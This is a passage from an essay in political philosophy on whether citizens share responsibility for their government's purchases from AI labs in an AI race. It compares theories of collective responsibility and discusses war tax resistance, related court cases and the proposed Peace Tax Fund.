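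The point about knowledge is a good defence for most people who voted for the government in 2024, since the winning platform did not mention contracts with the labs. Beerbohm can answer that responsibility continues after the election, because a voter who learns of an injustice can still protest. But this answer makes the vote less important than what the citizen does later.

### Taking part in the state

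In *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021), Pasternak argues that citizens can owe a share of the costs of a state's wrong without being to blame for it. She adapts Kutz's idea that people act together when each intends to do their part. In *Who should pay for a state's wrongdoings?* (2021), she explains that people who act together are entitled to a share of the benefits and must help to fix the wrongs they cause together. Large groups often make decisions that some members dislike, but those who keep playing their roles are still among the people acting together to carry out the decision.

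Most citizens of democracies play such roles by paying taxes, obeying the law and taking part in elections, all of which support the state's ability to make and carry out policies. Pasternak calls them "inclusive authors" of those policies, including the ones they oppose. Schwenkenbecher's *Comments on Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* gives the example of Spain in 2003, when polls found that more than 90 per cent of Spaniards rejected their government's decision to join the Iraq war. On Pasternak's account, Spain could still make them help pay compensation for the war.

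Collins, in *Avia Pasternak, Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, sets out two conditions for this kind of liability. Citizens must knowingly take part in the state's operations, and their participation must be genuine, meaning they would continue even if they could stop without unreasonable burden. The second condition may exclude members of an oppressed minority who see the state as an alien force, as well as most people living under a dictatorship.

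In Pasternak's scheme, shared participation also justifies equal shares of the cost only as a last resort, when no other ground on her list applies. A state should first make the people who are to blame pay if that is practical, though she thinks it almost never is. If the wrong came from a reasonable attempt to protect residents' rights, that alone makes roughly equal shares fair. People who profited from a wrong should pay before others do.

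The most direct criticism comes from Steinhoff's *Two Failed Accounts of Citizen Responsibility for State Action*, which addresses a 2013 version of Pasternak's theory. The paper describes a murder trial in which one juror votes "guilty" and the other eleven vote "not guilty". The law frees the defendant when a jury cannot agree, and he kills again. The lone juror took part willingly and knew the rules, but it would be absurd to ask her to compensate the victim's family. Steinhoff concludes that taking part in a group does not mean taking part in everything it does.

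This is a strong objection, though the juror's only contribution was a vote against the outcome, whereas a taxpayer who opposes a contract still helps to pay for it. But the law requires the taxpayer to pay, so the payment is poor evidence that she intends to take part.

Collins doubts Pasternak's reason for sharing costs. Pasternak compares joint action to a gamble, in which people give up control over what the others do and accept the result. Collins thinks people usually act together to gain control over something they could not influence alone. If officials then escape that control, it is less clear why everyone should pay equally. The Pentagon agreements, whose text the public could not read at first, seem to be a good example of officials escaping control.

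### A state that acts for its members

In "Collective Responsibility and the State" (2011), Stilz wants to hold citizens responsible without showing that they intended anything. She separates "blame-responsibility", which involves a moral fault, from "task-responsibility", a duty to repair a situation that one may not have caused. She worries that if citizens never have task-responsibility, states could become "responsibility-laundering machines", doing grave harm for which nobody is liable.

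Her argument starts from the premise, which she takes from Kant, that everyone has an equal right to freedom. If each of us tried to interpret and enforce this right alone, we would keep interfering with one another and defeat its purpose, so we need a state to do it for us. A state that does this credibly exercises our rights on our behalf. We have therefore authorized it, whether or not we chose to join, and must accept a share of responsibility for its acts. To qualify, a state must guarantee personal safety, basic subsistence, freedom of belief and expression, and a fair system of rights in which citizens have "a democratic voice and vote". Even then, citizens authorize only acts that could possibly count as an interpretation of their rights.

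Steinhoff replies with an imaginary Philosopher's Protection Agency, which protects him against his wishes and charges him for it. It does the job better than the police do, but it makes a reasonable mistake and confiscates his neighbour's gun. If Stilz were right, Steinhoff would have to help compensate the neighbour, although he never wanted the agency's services. Letting the agency's clients elect its leaders would not change this, because a restaurant owner who may vote on which gangster will extort money from him has not authorized the extortion.

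Stilz answered in correspondence that her view also rests on a duty to other people, since only a shared system of law lets us respect one another's freedom. Steinhoff responds that if an agency reliably stopped him from harming foreigners, it would not be acting on his authority either. His examples show that benefiting from protection is different from authorizing it. They are less damaging to a more modest version of Stilz's view, which holds that members of a decent state owe it to one another to divide its debts fairly, much as flat owners must share the cost when their building's roof injures a passer-by.

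Begby's *Collective Responsibility for Unjust Wars* (2012) raises another objection. It accepts Stilz's reasoning but argues that it could apply only to state acts that are unjustified yet excusable. Begby denies that the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Stilz's main case, was such an act, and doubts that there has been one in recorded history.

Some AI purchases might illustrate Stilz's theory better than Iraq does. Suppose an official reads METR's best guess that the risk from a lab's models is low, and buys one of the models to defend hospitals against cyberattacks. If the labs are running an unjustifiable risk, the official has made a reasonable mistake, and under the theory citizens could have to help put it right. A reckless purchase might fall outside what citizens authorized, which would leave the responsibility with officials. Citizens could therefore owe more for a reasonable mistake than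 for a reckless purchase, much as an employer often has to pay for a driver's mistake on a delivery but not for a robbery the driver commits on the way home.

Stilz's *Are citizens responsible for global wrongs?* (2023), a response to another theory, argues that collective culpability is hard to make sense of and that it is better to ask how particular individuals contributed to a wrong.

### Culpable officials and blameless citizens

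Lawford-Smith's *Not In Their Name* (2019) asks whether the state is a collective agent and whether ordinary citizens are members of it. If both were true, there would be a clear case for blaming the public for what the state does. She thinks a government can be an agent of the right kind, because it has goals, procedures for assigning roles, and people who guide their work by both. She thinks the citizenry as a whole doesn't meet this standard, because nobody assigns a voter in Ohio, for example, a task in carrying out the Pentagon's plans.

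Lawford-Smith therefore excuses individual citizens and blames people who work in public service, with more blame for those in higher positions. She rejects the reply that voters commission a government to act for them, as a client commissions a builder, because no voter commissions a government alone and voters as a group are not the kind of agent that could be jointly responsible for a commission.

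Beerbohm's theory suggests the best objection, which is that a voter might contribute to a government's wrongs without belonging to the government, just as someone who sells a gun to a gang can contribute to its crimes without being a member. Critics also complain that Lawford-Smith says too little about kinds of responsibility that do not involve blame. The political theorist Iris Marion Young described one in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006). On her view, people who take part in social processes that produce injustice share a duty to change those processes, and people with more power have to do more. This duty does not depend on their being guilty or on the public being a single agent.

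### Four neighbours

Four neighbours in Ohio all pay federal tax. One voted for the government in 2024, one voted against it, one is a citizen who never votes, and one is a permanent resident from Peru who cannot vote. Assume that the labs are wrong to impose the risks of an AI race and that federal purchases help them do it. The theories were written before the AI deals, so the table applies their general principles.

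| Neighbour | Beerbohm | Pasternak | Stilz | Lawford-Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | Accessory, with some blame | Liable for costs | Liable for costs | Not culpable |
| Opponent | Some responsibility, which protest reduces | Liable for costs | Liable for costs | Not culpable |
| Citizen who never votes | Accessory if she does nothing about the injustice | Liable if she knowingly supports the state in other ways | Liable for costs | Not culpable |
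| Resident without a vote | Probably not an accessory | Probably not liable as a participant | Probably not liable | Not culpable |

The theories conflict less than they appear to in the table, because Beerbohm and Lawford-Smith mainly discuss blame, while Pasternak and Stilz discuss who should pay. The opponent could be blameless, as Lawford-Smith holds, and still owe a share of the costs, as Pasternak holds.

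Beerbohm and Lawford-Smith disagree about whether the supporter is complicit. Beerbohm thinks she is, because her vote is a contribution. Lawford-Smith thinks she would be complicit only if she belonged to the agent that acted. If the opponent negotiated AI deals for GSA, Lawford-Smith would count her as culpable despite her vote, but not the supporter, who runs a bakery.

Lawford-Smith seems right about most voters. A supporter who cared about grocery prices and had never heard of the General Services Administration did almost nothing to bring about its AI deals. But it is hard to believe that voters can never be to blame. Beerbohm's account better describes a supporter who wanted the country to race regardless of the danger to other people and voted for the government for that reason.

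Pasternak and Stilz disagree about citizens who reject the state. Suppose the opponent regards the federal government as an occupying power and would renounce her citizenship if that were easy. Pasternak would excuse her because her participation isn't genuine, but Stilz would not, because the state secures her rights whatever she thinks of it. Schwenkenbecher points out an awkward result of Pasternak's position. A professional criminal who exploits the rule of law while pretending to obey it may not intend to support the state either, so he might escape a burden that his honest neighbours have to bear.

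The citizen who never votes is a harder case for Pasternak than for the others. She may obey the law out of habit or fear of embarrassment, without thinking of herself as supporting a state. Kutz requires some reflection on one's part in the group, while Pasternak says that continuous awareness is unnecessary, so Schwenkenbecher asks how much awareness intentional participation requires. If a moment's thought when filing a tax return is enough, nearly everyone participates intentionally, but if more is required, many people who ignore politics do not.

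People who don't vote may still have acted against an injustice. Brennan and Freiman (2025) point out in *There Is No Institutional Duty to Vote* that people could meet a duty to avoid complicity through volunteering or political activism. A nonvoter who spends her weekends campaigning for outside audits of the labs may do more to reduce the risks of the AI race than an opponent of the race who votes every two years and does nothing else.

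The resident escapes liability under Beerbohm's and Stilz's accounts mainly because she has no vote. Beerbohm ties liability to a democratic role, and hers is very limited, although she can protest and she benefits from American institutions. Stilz requires a democratic voice and vote. Pasternak's 2013 account requires membership under the group's own rules, which citizens have and residents do not. But the resident chose to live in the United States, whereas the other three may have been born there, so a theory based on intention has some trouble explaining why she should owe less. In practice she would pay anyway, since states raise compensation through taxes, which she owes regardless of how she would have voted.

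### A risk that may never materialise

Pasternak and Stilz designed their theories mainly for states that have already harmed someone. After an unjust war, for example, there are victims to compensate. If the AI race ends without a catastrophe, there will be no such victims, and if it ends in human extinction, nobody will be left to pay or receive compensation.

A citizen's liability could be tiny. Suppose the United States owed Australia $10 million for a break-in by one of its AI labs' agents. Divided equally among about 340 million Americans, that would be about 3 cents each, so anyone who objected to paying would be objecting to the principle rather than the amount.

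Liability still matters before a disaster, because Pasternak counts safeguards against further wrongdoing among the things a state owes. Citizens could share the burden of preventing a catastrophe from the AI race, for example by paying for audits or accepting that better models will arrive later. Stilz's idea of a task also applies to a danger that has not yet caused harm, since people can have a duty to repair a leaking dam before it bursts.

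Whether anyone can be *complicit* in a risk depends on whether imposing it is wrong even before any harm occurs. John Oberdiek argued in *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012) that exposing people to a risk can limit their freedom even if no harm follows, because it takes away safe options. A hidden trap makes a path unsafe for everyone who might use it, including those who never step on the trap. The risk of extinction from the AI race leaves people with no safe option, since a farmer in Peru, for example, cannot move to a country that extinction would spare.

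If imposing the risk is wrong, helping to impose it can also be wrong, as when someone lends a car to a drunk friend. But lending the car to a friend who has had one beer is different, and well-informed people disagree about which case the AI race resembles. Citizens who have read METR's best guess and honestly believe the risk is small deserve less blame than those who expect a disaster and support the race anyway. Supporters of an unjust war are less able to use this excuse once they can see that people have died. Uncertainty about the risk does not weaken the case for sharing the cost of precautions in the same way, because people take precautions against dangers they are unsure about.

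The size of each citizen's part is also hard to judge. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that federal purchases added one in a billion to the chance of killing eight billion people. That is eight expected deaths, or about a ten-millionth of a death for each of the roughly 77 million people who voted for Trump in 2024. American traffic causes about as many deaths for every nine miles driven. Pasternak, following Kutz, would reject this calculation because she thinks the size of a person's part does not matter. If causal contribution does matter, as Beerbohm thinks, the calculation suggests that an ordinary voter has about as much to answer for as an ordinary driver, and so has reason to take some care but little reason to despair.

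### Private firms as the main agents

Soldiers in an unjust war carry out the state's orders, so citizens who share responsibility for the state's acts share responsibility for the invasion. In the AI race, however, private labs decide how fast to train and how much to test. Pasternak's and Stilz's arguments imply that citizens are responsible for what their state does, which here means buying the models, but not that they are responsible for a training run at OpenAI. At most, citizens share responsibility for the government's contribution to the risks of the race. That contribution is probably small, since the contracts make up a small share of the labs' revenue.

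On Beerbohm's account, the voter becomes an accessory to an accessory. If a school board hires a coach company that overworks its drivers and so endangers other people on the road, a parent who helped elect the board is connected to the overwork through the hiring. The parent would bear much more responsibility if the board ran the coaches itself and overworked the drivers.

A failure to regulate the labs, by contrast, is the state's own failure. Citizens are therefore more closely connected to weak regulation than to a lab's shortcuts. A voter worried about complicity should probably care more about a candidate's views on AI law than about which chatbot the Pentagon chooses.

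Citizens can also support the labs directly. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot chooses to give a lab $240 a year. Her share of the four Pentagon agreements would be a few dollars a year, even if spending reached their ceilings, and she has to pay it. If knowingly giving money to a lab in the AI race makes people complicit, her subscription is stronger evidence of her complicity than her taxes. The same is true of a resident who cannot vote.

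### How much citizens must find out

According to the Blog of the APA's *Citizens' Accountability and Epistemic Constraints on Voting* (2026), most democratic citizens seem to know very little about politics. Political scientists often call this ignorance rational, because learning about policy takes time and one vote almost never changes the result. Few voters could probably describe GSA's AI deals.

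For Stilz, this ignorance makes no difference to who should pay, because citizens are liable as members. Pasternak also thinks citizens can author policies they have never heard of, because everyone knows that a state makes many decisions without telling its citizens, and people who support the state accept this. But she makes an exception for "deep secrets, misinformation, and deception". A deep secret conceals something outside the common project, which citizens could not in principle accept. Citizens remain responsible when the secret is shallow, such as the details of an ordinary intelligence operation.

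Schwenkenbecher asks how complete the ignorance has to be. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, people thought they were helping with a study of learning, so they did not intentionally take part in the study he was really conducting. Soviet citizens under Stalin, by contrast, knew that the Gulag existed even though nobody discussed it openly. (They might escape liability for other reasons, because the state forced them to take part.)

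By this standard, the AI deals were at most shallow secrets, because the government announced them even though it withheld the text of the Pentagon agreements. It would have been a deep secret if the government had privately agreed that a lab would skip its safety tests and told the public the opposite. No evidence of such an agreement has emerged.

False beliefs are a harder problem for Pasternak. Suppose the opponent watches a few videos and becomes convinced that the AI contracts are a front for a plot to abolish elections. She now understands the state's actions about as poorly as someone the state has deceived, so she may no longer count as an intentional participant. Her better-informed neighbour would still have to pay. Schwenkenbecher suggests that alienation should excuse people only if they took adequate care in forming such beliefs, which seems right.

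Beerbohm goes further and argues that ignorance can be a fault. In his view, citizens have a duty to form and revise beliefs about justice, and they cannot meet it by relying on party labels or other shortcuts. But he does not expect them to study every bill, because they leave ordinary legislation to representatives. For AI, this means a citizen should have some view about whether a country may endanger foreigners to gain an advantage, but doesn't need one about procurement tools such as "other transaction agreements".

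A reasonable standard would depend on how serious the issue is, how easily a citizen can learn about it, and how much time she has. If there are fifty serious public issues, spending an hour a year on each takes about an hour a week. In the hour on AI, she could learn that the labs themselves warn of catastrophe, that some outside reviewers think the current risk is low, and that the government buys from the labs without requiring them to slow down. She could not judge whether a model is misaligned, which METR's reviewers could not settle with far more time.

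A citizen who spends an hour reading about AI and concludes that the danger is small has done enough, even if she turns out to be wrong. Someone with two jobs and a sick parent may have a full excuse for not doing the reading. A person who stops reading because she suspects she would have to act on what she learned has a much weaker excuse. Her fault is still modest, since in a typical year the reading would have led her, at most, to write a letter and vote a little differently.

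A citizen is most plausibly complicit if they have read the labs' warnings, want the country to race without caring whom it endangers, and campaign for a government that will pay the labs to do it. Some people like this probably exist, but few of them can have voted for the AI deals in 2024, when hardly anyone was talking about such deals.

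## Refusing taxes: war tax resistance as a precedent

A citizen who thinks her taxes make her complicit in the AI race could refuse to pay them. Pacifists have refused to pay for war since colonial times, and they have already tried most of the arguments she would need.

### From Woolman to the telephone tax

Early American Quakers refused taxes that openly paid for war but kept paying general taxes, even when much of the money went to the military, according to the Satyagraha Foundation's *The Quaker John Woolman on War Tax Resistance*. In 1693 Benjamin Fletcher, the governor of Pennsylvania, wanted the colony's assembly to help pay for fighting the French and their Native American allies. He offered to spend objectors' money on civil costs such as officials' salaries, so that it would not be "dipped in blood".

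By 1755 some Quakers no longer accepted paying taxes that combined war costs with civil ones. John Woolman, a preacher from New Jersey, told the Yearly Meeting in Philadelphia of his scruple about paying such taxes. He and others then wrote to fellow Quakers that combining the costs did not make the war costs acceptable. Woolman found it "exceedingly disagreeable" to refuse a tax that most Quakers paid, but acting against his conscience seemed worse to him.

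Henry David Thoreau had a different aim, which was to withdraw his allegiance from the state altogether. In July 1846 he told the tax collector in Concord, Massachusetts, that he would not pay six years of overdue poll tax because of slavery and the Mexican-American War, and he spent a night in jail (Berger 2019). In his essay *On the Duty of Civil Disobedience* (1849), he argued that if a thousand people refused their taxes, it would be less violent than paying and letting the state shed innocent blood. But he also wrote, "I do not care to trace the course of my dollar." Refusing the poll tax could hardly keep his money from the army, since the tax went to Massachusetts and the federal government was fighting the war.

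The largest refusal came during the Vietnam War, after Congress raised a tax on telephone bills to help pay for the fighting. *Meet the Americans refusing to pay their taxes in protest* (Munis, 2026) reports that an estimated 200,000 Americans refused to pay this 10 per cent tax. Each withheld only a small sum, and the tax was obviously connected to the war.

### How people refuse, and what they risk

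Ed Hedemann, a freelancer in Brooklyn, has openly refused to pay federal income tax since 1970 and estimates that he has withheld about $85,000. He gave up salaried work because employers deduct tax before they pay wages. He owns no house or car that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could seize, and he pays bills by money order to keep his bank details from the IRS. He keeps a landline so that he can protest against the 3 per cent telephone tax.

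Missy Pidgeon, who works part-time on a vegetable farm in New Jersey, legally avoids income tax by earning too little to owe any. A single person under 65 can earn up to $15,750 before having to file a return. Pidgeon told Munis that she can live this way because her family supports her and she has no student debt.

Many refusers give the money they withhold to charity, as Hedemann does. In its June newsletter, the National War Tax Resistance Coordinating Committee (NWTRCC), which advises refusers, counted 85 households that redirected a total of about $162,000, or roughly $1,900 each (NWTRCC (2026)). Local funds gave away about $186,000 more. The IRS still treats redirected money as unpaid tax.

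A refuser faces interest and penalties, and the IRS can put a lien on her property or take money from her wages. Wilful refusal to pay is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $25,000 and, in rare cases, up to a year in prison. Lincoln Rice, NWTRCC's coordinator, says the IRS usually garnishes wages or collects in some other way, but that lying on a tax form makes prosecution much more likely. Collection has been light recently. NWTRCC's *More Than a Paycheck* (2025) reports that the IRS shrank from 103,000 employees to 74,000 after President Trump took office. By June 2026 the group had heard of only one levy on a resister during his presidency, apart from some seized state tax refunds.

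### How the courts have answered

The leading American case concerned social security taxes rather than military spending. Edwin Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter, refused to pay the taxes for his Amish employees because his faith teaches that the community should look after its own members. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the tax conflicted with his religion but ruled against him. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that if Lee were exempt, someone who believed war was a sin could claim an exemption from the military's share of her income tax. He wrote that "the tax system could not function" if religious groups could challenge taxes because of how the government spent them.

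Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but thought the Amish had an unusually good claim. Exempting them would probably save the government money, because they would give up their benefits too. He noted that a typical objector to government spending has nothing equivalent to offer.

Later appeals courts applied *Lee* to war taxes. In *Wall v. United States* (1985), a man had claimed a "war tax deduction" and been penalized for filing a frivolous return. The Eighth Circuit held that such penalties do not unlawfully punish people for their beliefs. In 1993 Congress passed the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which requires the government to use the least restrictive means when it burdens someone's religion. Priscilla Adams, a Quaker, relied on this law to resist war taxes, but in 1999 the Third Circuit ruled that making everyone pay was the least restrictive way to run a tax system.

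International bodies have been no more sympathetic. In *C. v. the United Kingdom* (1983), the European Commission of Human Rights considered the case of a Quaker technical writer in Oxfordshire who owed £90 in tax on his freelance earnings. He offered to pay if the government guaranteed not to spend the money on arms. He argued that a state which excuses pacifists from fighting, even when it is under threat, cannot justify making them pay for weapons in peacetime. The commission replied that the duty to pay tax "has no specific conscientious implications in itself", partly because no taxpayer can determine how the state uses their money. It added that he could campaign against arms spending.

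In *Dr. J. P. v. Canada* (1991), a Quaker who had paid the military share of her taxes into a private peace fund complained to the UN Human Rights Committee. The committee agreed that the right to freedom of conscience protects her objection to military spending, but held, giving almost no reasons, that refusing to pay the tax "clearly falls outside" that protection.

Seven British pacifists tried again in *R (Boughton & Ors) v HM Treasury*, which reached the Court of Appeal in 2006. They wanted to pay their taxes in full, but into a separate account that the government could not use for the military. Lord Justice Mummery refused them permission to proceed because the European decisions were so consistent, though he admitted that some of the reasoning in them "may be legally and logically unsound".

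His doubt seems justified. Someone can contribute to what others do with her money without controlling how they use it. The donors to Bazargan-Forward's Assassination Fund could not choose which of their banknotes went to the hitman, but nobody would call their donations neutral. Most taxpayers differ from the donors in that the law makes them pay.

### The Peace Tax Fund

In March 2026 a retired chaplain in California who objected to paying for the Iran war and immigration detention asked, "Is there a monetary conscientious objector program?" (*The New York Times*, quoted in TaxProf Blog, *They Want to Stop Paying Taxes as a Protest. There Are Consequences*). There is no such programme, though members of Congress have been proposing one since 1972.

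The current version, the Religious Freedom Peace Tax Fund Act, would let conscientious objectors pay their income, estate and gift taxes into a special account. The National Campaign for Peace Tax Fund's *About the Bill* explains that objectors would still owe the full amount, and that the Treasury could spend the money on anything except the military. Objectors would have to certify in writing that they oppose taking part in war in any form.

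Representative Jim McGovern, a Massachusetts Democrat, became the bill's sponsor in 2021. In November 2025 he told a meeting of war tax resisters that he planned to reintroduce it but faced an "uphill battle", according to NWTRCC. Congress has never passed it. If McGovern did reintroduce the bill, it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

The fund would not reduce military spending. Americans pay roughly $2.7 trillion a year in individual income tax, and the federal government spends about twice that on things other than the military. Even if every income taxpayer joined the fund, the Treasury could spend all their money on permitted purposes and pay for the military from other taxes and borrowing. Fletcher offered much the same arrangement in 1693. Woolman would not have been satisfied with it, though it may satisfy someone who wants only to keep her own money away from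 weapons.

### Whether paying under compulsion makes someone complicit

A taxpayer has a weaker version of the excuse that Lepora and Goodin give the bank teller at gunpoint. Hedemann and Pidgeon show that people can avoid income tax by arranging their lives around it. But few people can live on $15,750 a year, and someone with an ordinary job who refuses to pay will probably have the money taken from her wages later, with interest. She can hardly have a moral duty to give up her career to withhold a few dollars from an AI contract, so paying is at most a very small fault.

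Because taxes are compulsory, paying them is also poor evidence that someone means to do her part in an AI race. Mummery noted that the seven pacifists could publicly declare that they paid "by compulsion, under protest". Such a declaration is easy to make, and after it others can hardly claim that the payer took part willingly. Compulsion is a worse excuse for a taxpayer who wants the country to race and would have paid gladly.

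In the same case, the Treasury made two further arguments, on which the court did not rule. It said that taxes cannot be told apart once they enter the government's central fund, so nobody could show that the pacifists' own money bought weapons. It also said that a separate account would change nothing, because every payment adds to the government's general ability to spend. These arguments conflict. If every payment helps the government to spend, the pacifists do help to pay for weapons, whichever account their money goes into. The second argument is better, and it is a good objection to the Peace Tax Fund, but it does not relieve taxpayers of responsibility for what their taxes help to buy.

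A better reason to doubt that one taxpayer matters is that Congress doesn't set the military budget by adding up what each person pays. If a refuser withholds $2,000, the Treasury can borrow that amount, and the Pentagon's spending doesn't change. If the IRS then collects the debt with penalties, the government may end up with more money than if the refuser had paid on time. Refusal could reduce spending if so many people joined that borrowing became difficult, or if their example changed the minds of voters and politicians. Thoreau hoped that a state would give up war and slavery rather than jail every just person. During the Vietnam War, 200,000 people refused to pay the telephone tax, and the war went on for years.

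Redirected money does some good, since $1,900 buys a lot of food for a food bank. But a taxpayer who can afford it could donate the same amount without breaking the law.

Politicians still share Burger's fear that everyone would claim an exemption. McGovern said that some progressive members of Congress oppose the Peace Tax Fund because anti-abortion activists might use it for their own cause. If objectors could keep the money they withheld, funding for public services would soon depend on which taxpayers disapproved of them. Opponents of the AI race could withhold their share of the Pentagon's contracts with the labs, and supporters could withhold their share of the cost of regulating the labs. The Peace Tax Fund avoids this problem by making objectors pay in full, so nobody gains by faking an objection. The government could then offer similar accounts to many groups for little more than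 the cost of running them, but only because the accounts would not change its spending.

### About five dollars each

The four Pentagon agreements of 2025 have a combined ceiling of $800 million. Americans file a little over 160 million individual tax returns a year, so an equal share comes to about $5 per return over two years, or $2.50 a year. Married couples who file jointly would split that between them.

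People with higher incomes pay more tax, so dividing the cost equally is unrealistic. The contract ceilings average $400 million a year, which is about 0.015 per cent of individual income tax revenue. Someone who pays $10,000 a year in income tax would therefore contribute about $1.50 of it. This estimate is too high, because it assumes that the Pentagon spends up to every ceiling and that income tax covers the whole cost.

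War tax resisters object to a far larger sum. NWTRCC says nearly half of federal income tax goes to militarism, which would be almost $5,000 of the same bill. The share depends on what one counts. In 2019 the military received $676 billion of the $1.3 trillion in discretionary spending, which Congress decides each year, but only about 15 per cent of all federal spending, which also includes programmes such as Social Security. Even by the lower measure, the military's share is about a thousand times the labs' share. According to *Tax day* (Betts, 2026), many households' tax payments for the military rose by hundreds of dollars in a single year.

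If the taxpayer with the $10,000 bill withholds her $1.50 by claiming an "AI deduction" on her return, she risks the penalty for frivolous returns, now $5,000. If she instead files an accurate return and pays $1.50 too little, the late-payment penalty is half a per cent a month, or less than a cent, and the IRS may never try to collect the money. She could refuse to pay the military's whole share to make a bigger impression, but nearly all of that money would have nothing to do with AI.

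Refusing the telephone tax is a more encouraging precedent for a small refusal, because the sums withheld were also small. But that tax appeared on every phone bill, and Congress had openly raised it for the war. No tax is connected to AI contracts in a comparable way.

### Objecting to a risk

A pacifist who follows an absolute rule never to kill or pay for killing has the same reason to withhold £90 as £90,000. Nobody could follow an equally absolute rule against endangering people, since everyone who drives a car endangers somebody. An opponent of the AI race needs a qualified rule, perhaps never to help impose a grave risk on other people without a very good reason. Whether paying for the Pentagon's contracts breaks this rule depends on how large the risk is, how much the contracts add to it and what they achieve. Well-informed people disagree about all three.

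Her objection can still be a matter of conscience. Someone who refuses to help play Russian roulette with a stranger's life is acting on a moral conviction, whether or not the gun would have fired. Some West German opponents of nuclear power also withheld money over a risk in the late 1970s, when they refused to pay part of their electricity bills. They were paying a company that ran the kind of plant they feared, so their money was more closely connected to the danger than an American's taxes are to an AI lab's training runs.

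Laws that make room for conscience tend to favour absolute objections over selective ones. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the exemption from military service covered people who opposed all war, but not those who opposed only the war in Vietnam. The Peace Tax Fund bill sets a similar test, so someone who accepts ordinary defence spending but objects to paying AI labs could not use the fund. The Quaker in *C. v. the United Kingdom* also distinguished his position from that of someone who objects to "a particular military project", to reassure the commission that few others could make the same claim.

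There is no well-known case of anyone refusing tax because of the AI race. The refusers whom Munis and NWTRCC describe in 2026 mention Gaza, the war with Iran and immigration enforcement, among other reasons, but not AI. The nearest case may be Clara Vondrich, a lawyer who planned to withhold about $2,000 after the American strike on the school in Minab. The military used AI to help choose targets in the war with Iran, but Vondrich objected to paying for the killing, and she would have had the same reason to refuse if the military had not used AI.

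## What citizens who oppose the spending still owe

A citizen who votes against the government, writes to object to its AI contracts and pays her taxes only under protest probably deserves no blame for the purchases. She may still owe some help in reducing the risks of the AI race, or a share of the cost if harm results.

### Responsibility without fault

The political philosopher David Miller distinguishes two kinds of responsibility in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). People have outcome responsibility for a gain or loss that we can fairly attribute to their own actions, even if they did nothing wrong. In Miller's example, someone who damages a car while rushing another person to hospital may have acted admirably but may still owe the car's owner for the damage. Remedial responsibility is a special duty to put a bad situation right, whoever caused it.

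In *Distributing States' Duties*, Collins (2016) draws on Miller to list six connections that can give someone a remedial responsibility for a problem. The person may have caused the problem, be outcome responsible for it, be to blame for it, benefit from it, be especially able to fix it, or belong to a community with the victims. The connection that matters most depends on the case. If a climber is badly hurt, the strongest member of the team should go down with him, because he may need carrying. If he is only slightly hurt, his closest friend may be the better choice.

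A citizen who opposes the AI contracts is free from blame, but several of these connections still apply to her. She may benefit from the government's use of AI. Unlike a farmer in Peru, she can vote in the United States, and she shares a country with hundreds of millions of the people at risk.

Miller also thinks dissenters must sometimes help pay for what their group does. *A Critique of David Miller’s Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models* (Steinhoff, 2014) quotes Miller's example of a firm whose employees vote to keep a cheap process that pollutes a river. Miller thinks those who voted against it should still help pay for the clean-up, because they share the firm's income and had a fair chance to influence the decision.

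Steinhoff answers with the example of a club whose members go out together on Sundays. One member, Lee, often starts bar fights. Another, Wong, keeps voting to expel him but is always outvoted. Wong enjoys the outings and has a fair say in them, but it would be absurd to make him pay for Lee's fights.

Buying from a lab is more like keeping Lee in the club than like polluting the river, because the government doesn't decide how the lab trains its models. Citizens also had no fair chance to influence the Pentagon agreements of 2025, whose text they could not read. A citizen who opposed the contracts therefore has little outcome responsibility, if any. But if Wong can see that Lee is about to start another fight, he ought to warn the barman. Although he owes nothing for last week's broken nose, he has remedial responsibility because of what he knows and can do.

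### Acting with other people

When millions of people contribute to a problem, it is hard to say who should act. Iris Marion Young's posthumous *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) addresses such cases, and her best-known example is the sweatshop. The factory's owner says competitors will undercut him if he treats workers better, the exporter blames pressure from the big brands, and the shopper only wanted to buy a shirt. Punishing one owner may be right, but two more sweatshops may open elsewhere. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005) argues that people can fulfill their shared duty to change such a process only by acting together.

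Labs say that a rival would overtake them if they slowed down, which is much like the factory owner's argument. If Young is right, a citizen who only avoids contributing to the spending herself, for instance by refusing to pay taxes, has not done her part.

According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* account of *Responsibility for Justice*, Young thinks what people owe depends on their power over the problem, their privilege, their interest in solving it and their collective ability, meaning their ability to mobilize with others. An aide to the Senate armed services committee has power. An engineer with shares in a chipmaker has privilege, because she gains from the race and could afford to gain less. A member of a federal employees' union has collective ability, because the union already exists and can raise the matter with agencies. Everyone has nearly the same interest here, since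 human extinction would be as bad for a farmer in Peru as for anyone else.

Young thought that blaming people makes them defensive and lets others off too easily. Barry and Macdonald disagree in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?* They argue that if ten people push a rock onto a car and any five could have done it, all ten can be liable, and blaming one doesn't excuse the rest. They add that campaigns blaming Nike by name made it easier to recruit ordinary shoppers. Their objection is especially strong in the case of the AI race, because only a handful of companies run it and their chief executives are famous. A campaign can blame those companies and still ask citizens for help.

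### When opposition requires breaking the law

Candice Delmas asks for more in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). Philosophers' reasons for obeying the law include a natural duty to support justice, fairness to others who obey, a duty to rescue people in danger, and membership of a political community. Delmas argues that under injustice these reasons can require people to resist, sometimes by breaking the law. Crooked Timber's *A superb new book on the duty of resistance* stresses that she defends an obligation to resist, not just a permission. According to an LSE review (2019), one of her examples is the Freedom Riders, who challenged segregation on buses in the American South.

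AI spending could involve some of the wrongs that trigger this duty. TruePublica's *Book Review* mentions wrongs to people outside the political community, "deliberative inertia" and public ignorance. The AI race endangers foreigners, and Congress has never voted on whether to accept that danger.

But these wrongs fall far short of establishing a duty to break the law. According to a Rutgers review of *A Duty to Resist*, the usual theories of why we should obey the law may not imply the duties Delmas derives from them. Little, reviewing the same book, objects that Delmas does not consider how citizens could resist an injustice they know nothing about. In July 2025, for example, nobody outside the government and the labs could have had a duty to protest contract terms that were still secret.

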